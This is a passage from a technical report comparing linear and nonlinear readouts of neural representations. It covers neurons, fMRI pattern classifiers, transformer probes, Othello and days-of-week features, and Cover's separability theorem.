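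With limited inputs, even a rotation matters. In the two-neuron example from the invariance proof, a cell connected only to the first neuron would be 69.1% accurate, and one connected only to the second 84.1%. After a rotation by 45°, the first coordinate alone gives 81.4% and the second alone gives 50%, which is guessing. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen make a related point about experimenters: two populations with the same distances between stimuli can look very different to someone who records a few cells at a time. A neuron with few inputs is in much the same position. (The limit can also work the other way, since a cell with 10,000 inputs may have access to far more of the population than a researcher who has recorded 200 neurons.)

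A researcher also fits new weights for each property using labelled examples, whereas a neuron has only one set of weights at any given time and usually has no labels. Successful decoding shows that a suitably connected neuron could extract the property in one step, and perhaps that some neuron could learn to. It does not show whether any neuron does so, which is discussed later.

These limits make real neurons weaker than the best linear readout, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that single neurons can also perform simple nonlinear readouts, such as responding most strongly to inputs close to a preferred pattern. In the earlier example of a cell with equal means and unequal variances, a downstream neuron that prefers responses near the mean could reach 74.2%, compared with 62.1% for the best linear readout. If explicit information is what a biological neuron can read out in a single step,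 this information is explicit, although a linear decoder finds only part of it.

The argument needs one more step for brain scans, because no neuron takes voxel signals as input. If each voxel's signal is roughly a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons inside it, then a weighted sum of voxels is also a weighted sum of neurons. A successful linear readout from voxels therefore implies that the information is linearly accessible in the neurons too, though perhaps only to a cell with an implausible number of connections. A failed readout is only weak evidence that the neurons lack linearly accessible information.

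### What a transformer layer reads

The same argument looks stronger for transformers, because we know exactly how their components read information. Each token has a vector that passes through the whole network, and every component adds its output to it. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, start by multiplying this vector by matrices. Feed-forward layers multiply it by a matrix and then apply a nonlinear function to each result. The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score. Each row of these matrices is a set of weights, so every component starts by computing a collection of linear readouts.

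Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture forces features into linear form. They assume that components add their outputs to a shared vector and that the same parameters apply at every token position. They also assume that the output layer and the matrices that determine what content an attention head copies are linear interfaces. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in at least two different contexts and some fixed weighted sum of an interface's outputs gives a number that depends only on that value.

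The proof combines the interface's matrix W and the weights φ on its outputs into one set of weights on the shared vector, w = Wᵀφ. If two contexts have the same feature value, their vectors have the same dot product with w, so the vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The feature can therefore be read along the same direction in every context.

The theorem's conclusion mostly follows from the definition. A feature counts as communicable only if a weighted sum recovers it, and the theorem's conclusion is that a fixed direction recovers it. The theorem doesn't address the more interesting question of whether the features a network uses have to be communicable in this sense.

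In a more informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. (Three divided by two is 50, because twice 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97.) They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear one, called an MLP head. The network answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly. A linear probe, trained on the same vectors the head received but without influencing the network, got about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs, with different random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, which turns modular arithmetic into rotation. The linear probe succeeded in those runs too.

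Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that a linear output layer requires linear structure, while a nonlinear one only permits it. That seems right for the output layer, but the result counts against the wider argument from architecture. An MLP head also begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and it has the same basic form as the feed-forward layers in ordinary transformers. So a component whose first step is linear can use information that no linear readout can recover, as long as a nonlinear step follows.

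Copying by attention heads doesn't require information to be linearly accessible either. A head can copy the two values of an exclusive-or problem unchanged to another token, where a feed-forward layer can combine them. Only the output layer requires linear accessibility, and the requirement applies to the scores for the next token, not to every property a researcher might probe for.

The step that determines which tokens attention copies from is also nonlinear. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying weighted sums of one token's vector by weighted sums of the other's, and multiplication is the operation needed to compute exclusive-or. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance they describe may not hold for features used in this way.

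Their second line of evidence starts from the claim that the vector for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the France feature. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns the weights that read a feature. The vectors that carry the feature can point in a different direction. In the two-neuron example, the best weights are (1, 4), while the class means differ by (1, 1).

The claim holds up fairly well in practice, at least in larger models. Saurez and colleagues wrote phrases that describe a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, on each of four data sets, the class word's vector matched descriptions of its own class better than descriptions of other classes in at least 86% of attention heads. In the best head, the class words' directions alone were enough, without any training, to sort 84% of the animal descriptions into the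 correct one of six classes.

The best head in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, reached 25% accuracy on the same task. For six emotions its accuracy was 17%, which is chance, even though the model's output probabilities were highest for the right emotion 50% of the time. Saurez and colleagues list GPT-2 Small among the models that meet their architectural assumptions, so architecture alone can't explain why the method works so much better on LLaMA3-8B. Training probably matters a good deal. Saurez and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear structure to next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent.

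### Normalisation before the reading

Another difference between a probe and a layer is that most current transformers rescale the shared vector before a component reads it. GPT-2 and LLaMA also rescale it before the output layer, a step that Saurez and colleagues omit when they write the scores as a matrix times the final vector.

In a simple version, the component receives x divided by its length ‖x‖. A readout of the rescaled vector is positive when

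w·x + b‖x‖ > 0.

If b is zero, the division doesn't change the classification, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of w·x. If b is not zero, the boundary in the original space is no longer flat, so some properties become linearly readable and others stop being so. For example, a threshold on the first coordinate separates (1, 0) from (2, 0), but the two vectors are identical after rescaling. A probe fitted to the original vectors would detect a difference that is absent from the layer's input.

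Rescaling can also make a property linear. Suppose one class consists of all vectors in the plane within 30° of the first axis, and the other class consists of the rest. No straight line separates the two classes. After rescaling, the vectors lie on a circle and the wedge becomes an arc, which a single line can separate from the rest of the circle. To find out what a layer can use in its first step, it makes more sense to fit the probe to the rescaled vector, because that is what the layer receives.

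### Explicitness as cost of use

The single-step criterion is all-or-nothing, but the difficulties above are mostly matters of degree. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as making implicit information explicit. He later tied the degree of explicitness to how much computation it takes to recover or use the information. "The fifth root of 3,125" and "5" refer to the same number, but the first is less explicit because a reader has to calculate. Someone who has memorised the powers of five only has to recall the answer, so for them the first is nearly as explicit as the second.

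Kirsh argued against a picture of explicitness taken from written language. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) recounts that words on a page have a definite place and a definite meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and are immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh doubted that mental representations have these properties and replaced them with conditions on processing. One is that a reader must be able to read a symbol in constant time, meaning time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

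Whether a weighted sum counts as a single step depends on the hardware that computes it. A neuron adds its inputs more or less simultaneously, so adding a thousand takes about as long as adding ten. A computer that performs one multiplication at a time takes a hundred times as long for a thousand inputs as for ten. Linear readouts count as a single step in brains and neural networks because their hardware works in parallel.

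Kirsh's account grades information by how much computation it takes to extract. Linearly accessible information takes little, the exclusive-or label takes a little more, and the topic of an encrypted message takes vastly more. This scale seems closer to what people mean by "explicit" than a rule that puts the exclusive-or label and the encrypted topic in the same category. Usable information also depends on the reader, but it isn't measured in computational steps.

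Steiner objects that how easily information can be used depends on the reader's abilities and does not describe the representation. He finds two consequences of defining explicitness this way unacceptable. Information that only one specialised subsystem can reach and use would not count as explicit, although it is physically present and has effects. Knowledge stored in the strengths of a network's connections would count as explicit whenever the network could easily access it, even while the network is not accessing it and no activity carries it.

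The first consequence follows only if explicit information must be available for many different uses, as some of Kirsh's successors require. It does not follow if we ask about a particular reader, because the information is explicit for the subsystem that uses it. The second consequence is a fair point about the word "explicit", but it matters less for decoding studies, which start from activity that is actually present.

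Steiner proposes that a content is explicit when a distinct physical structure is active and has the function of carrying it. The structure can be spread over many neurons that also help to carry other contents, but the same complete set of active neurons can't explicitly carry two. This rules out a case that neuroscientists routinely accept, in which readouts with different weights recover two properties from one population. The proposal also still depends on a reader. Steiner allows that the meaning an interpreter assigns picks out the structure from the other active neurons, and what a structure has the function of carrying surely depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

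Any definition of explicit information seems to depend on a choice of reader. After any one-to-one recoding, a reader that first undoes the recoding gets exactly what a linear reader got before, and nothing in the vectors themselves makes one reader the right one. Explicitness is therefore a relation between a representation and a reader, as solubility is a relation between a substance and a liquid. Once the anatomy or the architecture fixes the reader, how much computation that reader needs is a matter of fact, so explicitness is not arbitrary or subjective.

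The best reason to treat the linear reader as the default is that almost all neurons and network layers can compute a weighted sum of their inputs, though they differ in which nonlinear operations they can perform. A wide range of readers can therefore extract linearly accessible information with little computation, provided they have enough of the inputs and can form the necessary weights. "Explicit" is harmless shorthand for this, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the next stage can extract only linearly accessible information.

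## How large the gap is in brains and neural networks

Researchers can estimate how much a linear readout misses by training a nonlinear decoder on the same representation and comparing the two scores. Some comparisons show no gap, while in others the linear readout misses most of what the nonlinear decoder recovers. The measured gap depends on the property, the representation, and how well the researchers trained each decoder.

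### Finding a target

In 2013 Pagan, Urban, Wohl and Rust compared two high-level areas of the monkey's visual system: the inferotemporal cortex (IT), from which Hung and colleagues had decoded objects, and the perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT. Each trial began with a cue that showed the target picture. A series of pictures followed, and the monkey had to shift its gaze to a response dot when the target appeared. Four pictures served as both targets and distractors, so there were 16 combinations of picture shown and picture sought, four of which were matches.

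The property to decode was whether the picture in view was the target. Knowing only the picture in view or only the target doesn't help. With two pictures instead of four, this would be the exclusive-or problem.

In *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust (2016) kept easier cues out of the comparison by having the decoder tell the four matches from only four of the 12 distractors, chosen so that each picture appeared once in view and once as the target among those four. Nine sets of distractors meet this condition, and they analyzed all nine.

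Suppose the neurons respond to the picture in view, i, and to the picture sought, t, but not to their combination, so that the average response is f(i) + g(t). The average over the four matches is then the mean of f plus the mean of g, and so is the average over the four distractors. The class means are equal, so LDA is at chance. LDA can do better than chance on this task only if some neurons already combine the two pictures.

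Pagan and colleagues used 164 neurons from each area, combined across recording sessions, and counted spikes from 50 to 220 milliseconds after each picture appeared, always before the eye movement. They applied LDA to both areas and also applied a maximum-likelihood decoder to IT. This decoder computes how probable the observed spike counts are for matches and for distractors, then picks the class that makes them more probable. If those probabilities are correct, no decoder can do better, so Pagan and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound.

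LDA did significantly worse than the maximum-likelihood decoder on IT. On the perirhinal cortex, it did about as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder did on IT. The two areas therefore contained similar amounts of information about matches, but more of it was linearly accessible in the perirhinal cortex. The information also arrived earlier in IT, as expected if the perirhinal cortex reformats what it receives. A researcher using only linear decoders would probably have concluded that the perirhinal cortex adds information about targets.

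The gap in IT depends on noise as well as geometry. Each comparison involves only eight combinations of pictures, and a hyperplane in 164 dimensions can separate almost any eight points. Unless the average responses follow the formula f(i) + g(t) exactly, some linear readout separates them perfectly. But if the departures from the formula are small compared with trial-to-trial variation, that readout will often be wrong on single trials.

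### Turning differences in spread into differences in average

The 2013 study explained the change between the areas with a model that combined pairs of IT neurons into pairs of model perirhinal neurons. The model relied on IT pairs whose responses were correlated differently across matches than across distractors.

To see why such pairs are useful, suppose two neurons' responses, measured from their averages, have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Their correlation is 0.8 for matches and −0.8 for distractors. Neither neuron is informative alone, and LDA is at chance because the class means are the same. But the sum r₁ + r₂ has variance 3.6 for matches, when the neurons rise and fall together, and 0.4 for distractors, when they offset each other. The variances are reversed for the difference r₁ − r₂.

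Squaring converts these differences in spread into differences in average. The quantity (r₁ + r₂)² averages 3.6 for matches and 0.4 for distractors, which a linear readout of the squares can use. Subtracting one square from the other gives

(r₁ + r₂)² − (r₁ − r₂)² = 4r₁r₂,

so the pair of squares computes a product, as the exclusive-or problem requires. If the responses are normally distributed, the sign of this product gives the right class 79.5% of the time, which is the best any decoder can do. The best straight boundary reaches 62.1%.

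Pagan and colleagues extended this idea from pairs to the whole population in 2016. They started from quadratic discriminant analysis, which generalises LDA to classes with different covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. Its score is

f(r) = rᵀQr + m·r + k, with Q = ½(Σ₂⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹).

If the covariances are equal, Q is zero and only the linear part remains. Otherwise the quadratic part can be written as a sum over the eigenvectors eᵢ of Q, which are perpendicular directions, each weighted by its eigenvalue λᵢ:

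rᵀQr = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·r)².

Each term is the square of a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, and the output is a weighted sum of these terms. In the two-neuron example, the eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of the two activities, with eigenvalues of 2.22 and −2.22. Standard models of complex cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) have the same structure, so a single stage of processing in the brain could plausibly carry out this computation.

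On IT, the quadratic decoder did significantly better than LDA (p = 0.022) and almost as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder. It did about as well as LDA did on the perirhinal cortex. Signals about which picture is in view are weaker in the perirhinal cortex than in IT. They were also weaker in the decoder's squared responses, although the decoder had not been fitted to reproduce this difference.

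Not every nonlinear stage helps. Pagan and colleagues replaced the eigenvectors with 164 random directions and fitted a separate nonlinearity to each instead of squaring. On average this was no better than LDA, and even 1,000 random directions improved performance only slightly. About 14,000 would match the quadratic decoder exactly. Principal components also failed, because the directions of greatest variation in IT mostly reflect the picture in view, and matches and distractors overlap heavily along them.

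Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust had tested a forerunner of this decoder in *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*. They first removed the best linear discriminant from the IT responses, then looked for directions in which matches and distractors differed in variance. A linear readout of the squared responses along these directions came close to the ideal observer and did far better than a linear readout of the raw responses. They concluded that most of IT's information about matches lies in the variances of the classes.

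A neuron has no direct access to a covariance matrix, so the 2016 paper also proposes a rule for learning the directions. A synapse strengthens when its input and the neuron's output are active together on match trials, and weakens when this happens on distractor trials. The rule is guaranteed to find the right directions only if the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. Pagan and colleagues tested it on artificial responses that had the same covariances as the recorded ones but no difference in means. LDA performed near chance and the quadratic decoder near 100%, and the learning rule approached the quadratic decoder's performance after about 1,000 training trials.

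These results come from new trials of the same 16 combinations. The quadratic decoder did not generalise well to combinations it had not been trained on. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of combinations. It is therefore uncertain how much of the nonlinear information in IT belongs to a general code for "this is the target" and how much is specific to these pictures.

The gap also varies with the task. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, recorded from IT while two monkeys searched for objects that could change in position, size and background. They found a linearly separable match signal in IT that reflected the monkeys' confusions. This is consistent with the earlier study, because a linear readout can succeed while a nonlinear one does better, but it rules out the idea that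 match signals become linearly separable only after IT.

Earlier parts of the visual system also carry a mixture of linear and nonlinear information. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, two monkeys saw a striped pattern and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range. The orientation itself, measured from the middle of the range, has the same mean in both cases, so a weighted sum of it would be useless. But V1 neurons respond nonlinearly to orientation, so a neuron that prefers the middle of the range fires more on average when the range is narrow. The V1 recordings contained both linear and nonlinear information about the width of the range.

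### Signals planted in simulated brain scans

Few brain imaging studies used to compare linear and nonlinear classifiers. Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012), in *What Makes a Pattern?*, searched the literature in August 2011 and found 115 fMRI studies that used pattern classifiers. Of these, 110 used linear methods and 16 used nonlinear ones, including 11 that used both.

They planted signals in simulated scans to see what linear methods could miss. Each simulation had a 12-by-12 square of voxels and 240 time points, which alternated between state A and state B in blocks of ten. The signal was confined to a circle of radius three voxels. They added noise everywhere, then smoothed the images. They compared a t-test on each voxel, a linear SVM, and an SVM with radial basis functions, a nonlinear classifier that scores an input by its closeness to training examples. The classifiers used one voxel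 and its four nearest neighbours at a time.

When the whole circle was more active in B than in A, all three methods found most of it. When the signal was stronger but present in only a quarter of the voxels, all three detected it, although the t-test missed parts of the circle. When half the voxels, chosen at random, responded in the opposite direction to the rest, the t-test missed most of the circle and the two classifiers did about equally well.

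In the last simulation, only the nonlinear SVM succeeded. The circle contained two groups of voxels. In state A, one group was active above its baseline and the other below, and over time they swapped. In state B, neither group was active. Without noise, the patterns for A are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the pattern for B is (0, 0). B is the midpoint of the two A patterns, so no linear readout can classify all three correctly.

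Without noise, a straight boundary could be right 75% of the time by separating one of the A patterns from the rest. Training a linear SVM would not produce that boundary, because its loss is convex, like the logistic loss in the exclusive-or example, and is again minimized by setting every weight to zero. In this case, the linear SVM's failure exaggerates the limits of linear readouts.

Any single voxel in the circle is far from its baseline in state A and near it in state B, so the square of its signal reveals the state without using other voxels. Kragel and colleagues' description of this signal as carried only by the interaction between voxels is therefore not quite right. Each voxel's signal has the same mean in both states but a different variance. The information would be purely in an interaction if the two groups had the same sign in A and opposite signs in B, with each group equally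 often above and below its baseline in both states.

They also state that a linear classifier can use only voxels that are informative individually. The earlier example of two voxels with shared noise is an exception, since the uninformative voxel improves the readout by cancelling noise in the informative one. But their advice to try more than one kind of classifier on small regions is sound. The simulation shows that linear methods can miss a strong signal, but it doesn't show how often real scans contain signals of this kind.

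### The rest of a network as a nonlinear decoder

In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of artificial networks that classify images, without changing the networks, and found the rise in separability with depth mentioned at the start of the report. In a plain feed-forward network, comparing these linear probes with a nonlinear decoder requires no extra training, because the layers after any given layer already take in its vector and produce a category. Suppose a linear probe on the third layer is 40% accurate and the whole network is 75% accurate. Then the third layer contains enough information for at least 75% accuracy, and the linear probe falls at least 35 percentage points short of what a nonlinear decoder could achieve.

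This gives only a lower limit on the gap, because a different decoder of the third layer might do better than the rest of the network. (The perirhinal cortex plays the same role for IT as the rest of the network does for the third layer, provided that its information about matches comes from IT.) It also works only for a property that the network was trained to output. For any other property, researchers have to train their own nonlinear probe.

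### Black or white, mine or yours

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in Othello games, giving it only lists of moves. Othello players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 64 squares, and stones trapped between two of the opponent's change colour. To find out whether the network represented the state of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the state of each square. They needed nonlinear probes to recover the colours of the stones reliably.

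Nanda and colleagues then changed the label to "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent). According to figures from Lee and colleagues, this cut the error rate of linear probes from 25–38% to about 1% by the fourth layer.

Let c be 1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let m = c·t, which is 1 when the stone belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. Since t² = 1, c = m·t. If the network's vector has one direction for m and another for t, reading out colour requires multiplying m by t, which is the exclusive-or problem again. A linear colour readout would need the same weights as the ownership readout on Black's turns and the opposite weights on White's, so no fixed set of weights works for both. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

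The representation was the same in both studies. Anyone who can read m and t from a vector can work out c, so the vector contains as much information about colour as about ownership. The gap for colour was real and is still there, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it that the network keeps a nonlinear record of the board.

A researcher could have discovered this without guessing the better label, by training one linear colour probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Each should do about as well as the ownership probe, because within each group colour and ownership are either the same label or exact opposites. If holding a third variable fixed removes a gap, the nonlinearity is probably an interaction with that variable.

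Researchers who try labels until one is linear risk a trivial result, because any label defined as the output of a linear readout is linearly accessible by construction. Ownership is a better candidate because it has a meaning in the game that doesn't depend on the readout. The rules are the same for both players, and a legal move has to trap the opponent's stones between two of the player's own. A network that records ownership can therefore use one rule to predict moves for both sides, but it would need two if it recorded colour.

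### Stated and computed properties in language models

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for nonlinear probes. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from six spatial relations and 61 everyday nouns, a tenth of which they reserved for testing. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the relation from the model's vector at the last token before the full stop.

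Both the linear and nonlinear probes had an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8 and 16. At layer 24, the linear probe's accuracy was still 1.00, while the nonlinear probe's was 0.97.

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes spatial relations linearly. The scores support this for the relation named in the sentence, but the test was easy. The word "above" comes just before the second object, so the network only has to copy information about a recent word to the final token. A harder test would use relations that the text implies but doesn't state. For example, if the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, the test could be whether a probe can predict where the lamp is relative to the table.

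At the other extreme, the nonlinear output layer in the division network of Saurez and colleagues outscored a linear probe by about 75 percentage points. The property being probed was the answer to a calculation that the output layer still had to finish. The contrast with the spatial sentences suggests that a gap is more likely when the label depends on a computation the network hasn't finished, though two studies of such different networks aren't enough to establish a general rule.

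A failed linear probe is hard to interpret without a nonlinear comparison. In work cited by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others studied two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations of relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not of rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may represent the rarer relations nonlinearly, or they may not have learned many companies' chief executives. A successful nonlinear probe on new companies would favour the first explanation, but a failed one would leave both explanations possible.

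### Days of the week

Some features need more than one direction but are still accessible to linear readouts. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months in the same way. Lee and colleagues list this as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, according to which every feature a network uses corresponds to a single direction.

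To see what a linear readout can do with a circle, place day k, numbered from 0 to 6, at

x = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

If the weights are the vector for Tuesday, the weighted sum is 1 for Tuesday, about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for every other day. A threshold at 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from the other days. The same method works for each day, so seven linear readouts identify the day without error, and a nonlinear decoder cannot do better.

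A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear readout can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest. It can pick out the weekend but not the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Of the 128 ways to divide the days into two labelled groups, 44 are linearly separable.

The result also depends on how the days are labeled. If a researcher numbers the days and fits a single weighted sum to the numbers, the best fit explains only about 66% of their variance, whichever day comes first. Around the circle, any weighted sum rises for part of the way and falls for the rest, while the day number rises steadily and then drops all at once. The poor fit is due to the numbering, since the same vectors allow a perfect readout of the day's name.

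Arithmetic with days is a different matter. Moving every day forward by two is a rotation of the circle, which is a linear operation. But if the number of days to add, b, is itself a variable on a second circle, the position of the answer depends on products:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β,

where α and β are the angles of the starting day and of b. No linear readout of the two circles can compute this. In a week with only two days, each circle would shrink to the points 1 and −1, the sines would vanish and the formula would become the exclusive-or product. So a linear readout can recover each circular feature but not their sum, until a nonlinear step has computed the sum and placed it on a circle of its own.

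In the concentric shells mentioned earlier, if the property is the distance from the centre and the vectors in each shell point in all directions, every shell has its mean at the centre. LDA then fails, and no straight boundary separates an inner shell from the one around it. Lee and colleagues present both shells and circles as counterexamples to the one-direction view, but only the shells necessarily create a gap between linear and nonlinear readouts of the feature itself.

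### How training distorts a measured gap

The gap of interest is the difference between the best linear readout and the best decoder of any kind. A study measures the difference between two trained decoders, each of which may fall short of the best:

measured gap = true gap + linear decoder's shortfall − nonlinear decoder's shortfall.

The nonlinear decoder usually has the larger shortfall, because it has more to learn. For 164 neurons, a linear readout has 164 weights and a constant. The quadratic decoder has 13,530 further numbers to estimate in the matrix Q. For vectors of 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the figure is about 8.4 million. (The section on coordinates returns to quadratic probes of language models.)

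In one example, 164 independent units are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the state of one unit in the easy version and the product of two units' states in the hard version. A researcher who doesn't know which units matter fits a nearest-mean readout to all 164 units in the easy version and to all 13,366 pairwise products in the hard version. Chance differences between the class means on irrelevant features add noise to the readout's score, so with N training examples and D irrelevant features, its accuracy is approximately Φ(√(N/D)).

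| Training examples | Label is one unit, readout of all units | Label is a product, readout of all products |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The information is complete in both versions, and both readouts would be perfect with unlimited data. In the hard version, LDA on the original units stays at chance. The readout of products is only 11 percentage points more accurate with 1,000 examples, but would be 50 points more accurate with enough data. A method that assumed only a few products matter would learn much faster, but it would do worse if that assumption were false.

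The spatial probes have a smaller version of the same problem. A neural network with standard units can reproduce any linear readout, so the best nonlinear probe can't be worse than the best linear one. But at layer 24, the trained nonlinear probe was three points worse. This negative gap must come from training or from chance variation in the test. If the true gap were two points, this comparison could easily have hidden it.

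The comparison can also overstate the gap. If a strong penalty or a small sample holds back the linear decoder, the nonlinear one can score higher even when the best linear readout is just as good. Kragel and colleagues' last simulation had a version of this problem, because the linear SVM scored below what a straight boundary can achieve. A powerful probe can also score well through its own learning. The next section describes how researchers use random networks to examine this possibility.

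A study that finds no gap rules out only the kinds of nonlinear information that its decoders could have found. Suppose three units are each 1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common, and the label is the product of all three. Both classes have the same mean and covariance, so LDA and the quadratic decoder each give every input the same score, even though the three units completely determine the label. Someone who compared only these two decoders would find no gap and might conclude that the units contain no information about the label.

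Researchers can make a null result more informative by adding a nonlinear signal of known strength to the real recordings, as Kragel and colleagues did with simulated ones, and repeating the analysis with the same decoder and number of examples. If the decoder finds the added signal, they can rule out natural signals of that form and strength; otherwise, the decoder could have missed a natural signal too.

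## When a linear readout succeeds too easily

A linear readout can fail even when the information is present. It can also succeed and suggest structure that isn't there, because with enough coordinates a hyperplane separates almost any two classes. Even a good score on held-out data may reflect how rich a representation is more than how it is organised.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

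In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a hyperplane can handle. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n points into two labelled classes. In d dimensions, a readout with a constant term can separate

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

of them, where (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

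Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend both ways is the count for one dimension fewer:

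C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

Repeating this step gives the formula. The sum here has one more term than Orhan's because Orhan counts hyperplanes through the origin, while the count here allows a constant term, which works like one extra coordinate (*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, 2023).

In a plane, a line can separate all 8 binary labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 22 of 32 for five, and 32 of 64 for six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a line cannot separate are exclusive-or and its reverse.

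Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 100% up to n = d + 1 and exactly 50% at n = 2(d + 1). With 100 neurons, it is about 95% for 180 examples, 50% for 202 and 0.1% for 250. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) explain in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* that the drop becomes sharper, relative to n, as the number of dimensions grows. For a language model's vectors of 4,096 entries, the share reaches 50% at 8,194 examples, more than many probing studies have.

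Real data usually aren't in general position. The inputs often vary in far fewer ways than the vectors have entries, which lowers the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend Cover's result to such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. If vectors of 4,096 entries all lie in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, hyperplanes through the origin can separate half of all labellings at 100 examples instead of 8,192. Curved sets allow more separable labellings if they spread across more directions. A one-to-one nonlinear map that bends a flat sheet through extra dimensions can therefore make many more labellings separable without adding any information.

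### Why every wide network can look the same

A related problem affects comparisons between networks. Suppose a measure scores how similar two representations of the same n inputs are, and the score doesn't change under any invertible linear transform of either representation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a measure can't distinguish between representations whose n vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as inputs. Two such representations X and Y get the same score when each is compared with a third representation Z, whatever Z is.

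The proof uses only the fact that, for any two sets of n linearly independent vectors, an invertible matrix maps one to the other. The measure therefore treats X and Y as the same representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from one with random weights.

The set of readouts available on those n inputs is equally uninformative. When the vectors are linearly independent, weights can be chosen to produce any list of n scores, so a hyperplane can separate any labelling of the inputs in both networks. Kornblith and colleagues regard this as a practical problem because some convolutional network layers have more units than there are training examples.

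They also argue that the size of a direction is a real feature of a network. Gradient descent learns first along directions of large variance, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components. A fully invariant measure gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their large components or only in their small ones. The case for invariance is that the next layer can undo any invertible matrix by adjusting its weights, so the network's output need not change. That argument concerns what a finished network computes, while the argument about size concerns how a network learns.

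### What held-out data do and don't repair

Testing on new examples exposes a readout that has merely fitted coin-toss labels, because it will be right only about half the time.

With few examples, however, the training labels barely constrain the predictions. Orhan's proof also shows how often this happens, because a labelling leaves the new point's class open exactly when it can be extended with either class. The share of such labellings is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d). For four points in a plane it is 8/14, or 57%, and for ten points it is 22%. With 100 coordinates it is close to 100% for 150 examples and still 11% for 1,000. When the labels leave the class open, the prediction depends on the training rule, usually through its penalty on large weights. A good held-out score then means that the training rule happened to suit the data.

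More data solve that problem but leave another. The properties that researchers probe for, such as the position of an object or the topic of a sentence, are regular functions of the input. A readout can recover many such functions from almost any sufficiently rich recoding of the input, including a random one, and still generalise to new examples.

### Random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, build their case on this point, which goes back to work on random features by Rahimi and Recht in 2007. Suppose a system computes d features of an input x, each drawn at random from a large family, such as cosines with random frequencies. Write ψ(ω, x) for the feature with random parameters ω. Suppose also that the property z is a weighted average over the whole family:

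z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(ω, x)],

where β(ω) is the weight of each feature. The average over the d features that the system happens to have,

(1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ(ωᵢ, x),

then estimates z(x), much as a poll of d voters estimates a national average. It is also a weighted sum of the system's features, so it is a linear readout. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest size of any feature and R² limits the average squared weight. Doubling the number of features halves this bound, and nobody has trained the features at all.

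Under this argument, some properties are still hard to decode. A smooth property may need only a modest R, but the product of many on-off units can need an R so large that no practical number of random features is enough.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with known ground truth. Each input was a pair of numbers drawn uniformly from a square. They passed the pair through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a network with one hidden layer. They left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the two numbers through a linear readout, either with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

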